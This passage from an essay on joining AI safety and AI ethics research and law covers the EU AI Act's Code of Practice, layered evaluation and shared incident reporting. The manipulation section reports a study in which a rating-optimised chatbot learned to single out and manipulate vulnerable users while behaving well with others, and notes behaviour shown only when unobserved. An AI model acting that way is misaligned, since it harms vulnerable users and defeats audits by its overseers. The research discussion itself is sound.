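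The MIT team later used a language model to sort more than 900 laws and other governance documents by the risks they cover. This is a useful way to find neglected subjects, but a mention of a risk, such as the mention of discrimination in the third draft of the Code, is weak evidence of protection.

### Testing models, people and society

In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to bring the two kinds of research together. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* divides testing into three layers:

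1. *Capability*: what does the system produce under test? For example, does it give wrong medical advice?
2. *Human interaction*: what happens when people use it? Do patients believe the advice and act on it?
3. *Systemic impact*: what happens once many people use it? Do fewer people see a doctor, and does public health suffer?

Weidinger and colleagues reviewed the available tests and found that most covered only the first layer. Tests of the other two layers are slower and more expensive because they need human participants or data from whole populations. A high score in the first layer may be a poor predictor of results in the second, as Hong and colleagues' biology trial suggests.

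Others have since worked on the second layer. *Beyond static AI evaluations* (2024), by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, explains how to design tests with human participants, including how to choose a realistic use and decide what harm to measure. The Code of Practice reflects some of this thinking. Companies that sign it have to monitor their models after release, and the methods it suggests include experiments with people and consultation with affected groups. But the code lets them test a model's capabilities "and/or" its effects, so a company can do much of its testing in the first layer.

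Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, criticises the law behind the Code for a related reason. She argues that if regulators treat systemic risk as a technical property of a model, they will ask for technical fixes and neglect the institutions that determine whether anyone gets hurt. The Code only partly addresses this. It directs companies to consider how many people use a model and how closely humans supervise it, but a developer can do little about problems in the institutions that use the model, such as understaffing in a hospital.

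### Proposals to bring the research fields together

The first proposals to join the two approaches came years before the public quarrels of 2023. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the two groups' problems were connected. Work on making today's systems understandable could help people control more powerful ones, and rules that governments adopt now could shape how they handle later dangers.

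In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone (2020) pointed out that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions. People can disagree about how advanced the AI is, how far away its effects are, how certain those effects are and how extreme they would be. A hacking agent in 2026 already exists and has immediate effects, but the worst attack it could enable is extreme and uncertain. Neither label fits it, so researchers who disagree about it should say which of the four questions they disagree on.

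In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the groups could cooperate without settling their differences. They used the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people support the same action for different reasons. For example, a safety researcher might support a rule requiring companies to report incidents because small failures can be early signs of large ones, while an ethics researcher might support it so that injured people can find out who is responsible.

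In 2023, prominent people in AI risk research and AI ethics asked the EU to regulate general-purpose models, though for different reasons. Such an agreement can break down when a regulator has to divide a limited budget. If an agency can investigate only ten incidents a year, it has to decide whether a near-miss in a laboratory matters more than a wrongly refused loan, and the two groups would disagree about which to choose.

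The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, gives both groups a place to meet. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people can attend the same conference and still talk past each other, for instance in separate sessions. They recommend starting with shared problems and leaving open whether the communities or their philosophies can or should come together. This seems sensible, because two researchers can test the same chatbot even if they disagree about the risk of extinction. But there is not yet good evidence that joint projects produce better research than separate ones.

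### One problem in both fields: manipulation by chatbots

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot trained to earn high ratings from users. The chatbot can raise its ratings by pleasing people in ways that harm them, a danger familiar to safety researchers. Marcus Williams and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the model could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

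An average can hide this behaviour. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the chatbot manipulates them in half of their conversations, the overall rate is only 1%. An inspector who reads 100 conversations at random has a 37% chance of finding no manipulation (0.99¹⁰⁰). An inspector who reads 100 conversations with vulnerable users will find it in about 50.

Ethics research helps here because it has long compared results between groups, as the *Gender Shades* audit did with face analysis. Ethics researchers would also ask which users are vulnerable and how a company makes money from them. Strauss and colleagues mention lawsuits against Character.ai, whose companion bots allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. The plaintiffs call the bots "addictive-by-design", an accusation against the company's business as much as its model.

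Safety researchers can add tests for behaviour that the chatbot shows only when nobody seems to be watching. Without these tests, ethics auditors might assume that it treats testers and customers alike. The researchers can also try training methods that don't reward manipulation.

The remedies can conflict. To protect vulnerable people, the chatbot might have to work out who is lonely or depressed, which means inferring very sensitive information about everyone. A safety researcher might consider this a useful safeguard, while an ethics researcher might object to it as surveillance. One compromise would be to limit risky chatbot behaviour for all users, though this would disadvantage those who didn't need protection.

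The law is divided in a similar way. Manipulation is one of the four compulsory risks under the Code, but the final definition refers to "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". A developer could argue that a chatbot that harms a few thousand lonely teenagers falls outside that definition. The AI Act separately bans systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban isn't limited to the most capable models, so it could cover the companion chatbot even if it runs on a modest one. A regulator would still have to prove the manipulation and the harm, and the developer's own tests could provide much of the evidence.

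### Laws that refer to each other

Maldonado would keep laws on advanced models separate from laws on uses but have them refer to each other where appropriate. For example, if a developer's tests for a frontier-model report showed that the model treated dialects differently, a cross-reference could require the developer to warn companies that use the model for hiring. Each law would still apply under the same conditions as before, so those companies wouldn't have to prepare a plan for managing biological weapons risks.

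The AI Act already requires model providers to inform the companies that build on their models. But CDT found that the third draft of the Code made providers document their measures for detecting bias and didn't require them to share those measures with the companies. A hiring firm might then repeat tests its supplier had already done, or assume the supplier had done tests that it hadn't. Requiring suppliers to share their results and state plainly what they didn't test would add little work.

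Firms that use a model also need to pass information back. Suppose that 20 firms use the same model and each has an independent 5% chance per year of noticing a particular flaw. If they share their discoveries, each firm's chance of learning about the flaw within a year rises from 5% to 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Shared incident reporting could help join the two approaches. In the EU, a hiring firm reports a serious incident to a national authority, while the provider of an advanced model reports to the AI Office. The AI Act defines a serious incident the same way for both. If every report named the underlying model, an official could notice that five firms in four countries had the same problem.

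A shared system could also fill up with trivial reports, and companies might fear that competitors would learn their secrets. Officials can manage both problems by publishing only the pattern and the name of the model.

### The case for keeping them separate

Laws work better when they are precise, but a broad law on advanced models would be hard to make precise on issues such as bias. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which are incompatible. Lawmakers writing a hiring law can choose a definition that suits hiring, but in a law on general-purpose models they would have to choose one for every use or leave the choice to the developer.

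Maldonado also warns against turning the frontier category into a "catch-all". If the AI Office's staff had to examine every possible harm from every large model, they would have less time for the few models that can break into computer networks. Covering both subjects in one law could be politically risky too. Colorado dropped its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination in 2026, and if the same statute had contained rules on catastrophic risk, lawmakers might have weakened those at the same time.

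Keeping the research fields separate also has advantages. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that forcing them together could weaken independent lines of inquiry. Two groups with different assumptions are less likely to make the same mistake. Ethics researchers also need enough distance from AI companies to criticise them, and many safety researchers work for those companies. Researchers on a joint project that depended on company money or access might find it harder to publish results that embarrass the company.

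The two sides could also cooperate in name only. A company could mention fairness in its safety report, or extinction in its ethics policy, without changing how it builds its systems. Open disagreement is sometimes more useful because it forces each side to defend its evidence.

These are good arguments against a single field or a single law, but they don't justify withholding test results from a hiring firm or ignoring the other field's research. Separate laws also create a danger, as the dispute over the Code illustrates, because each set of rule-makers can assume that another law deals with a harm. Someone therefore has to check that the other law applies to the same company and is already in force.
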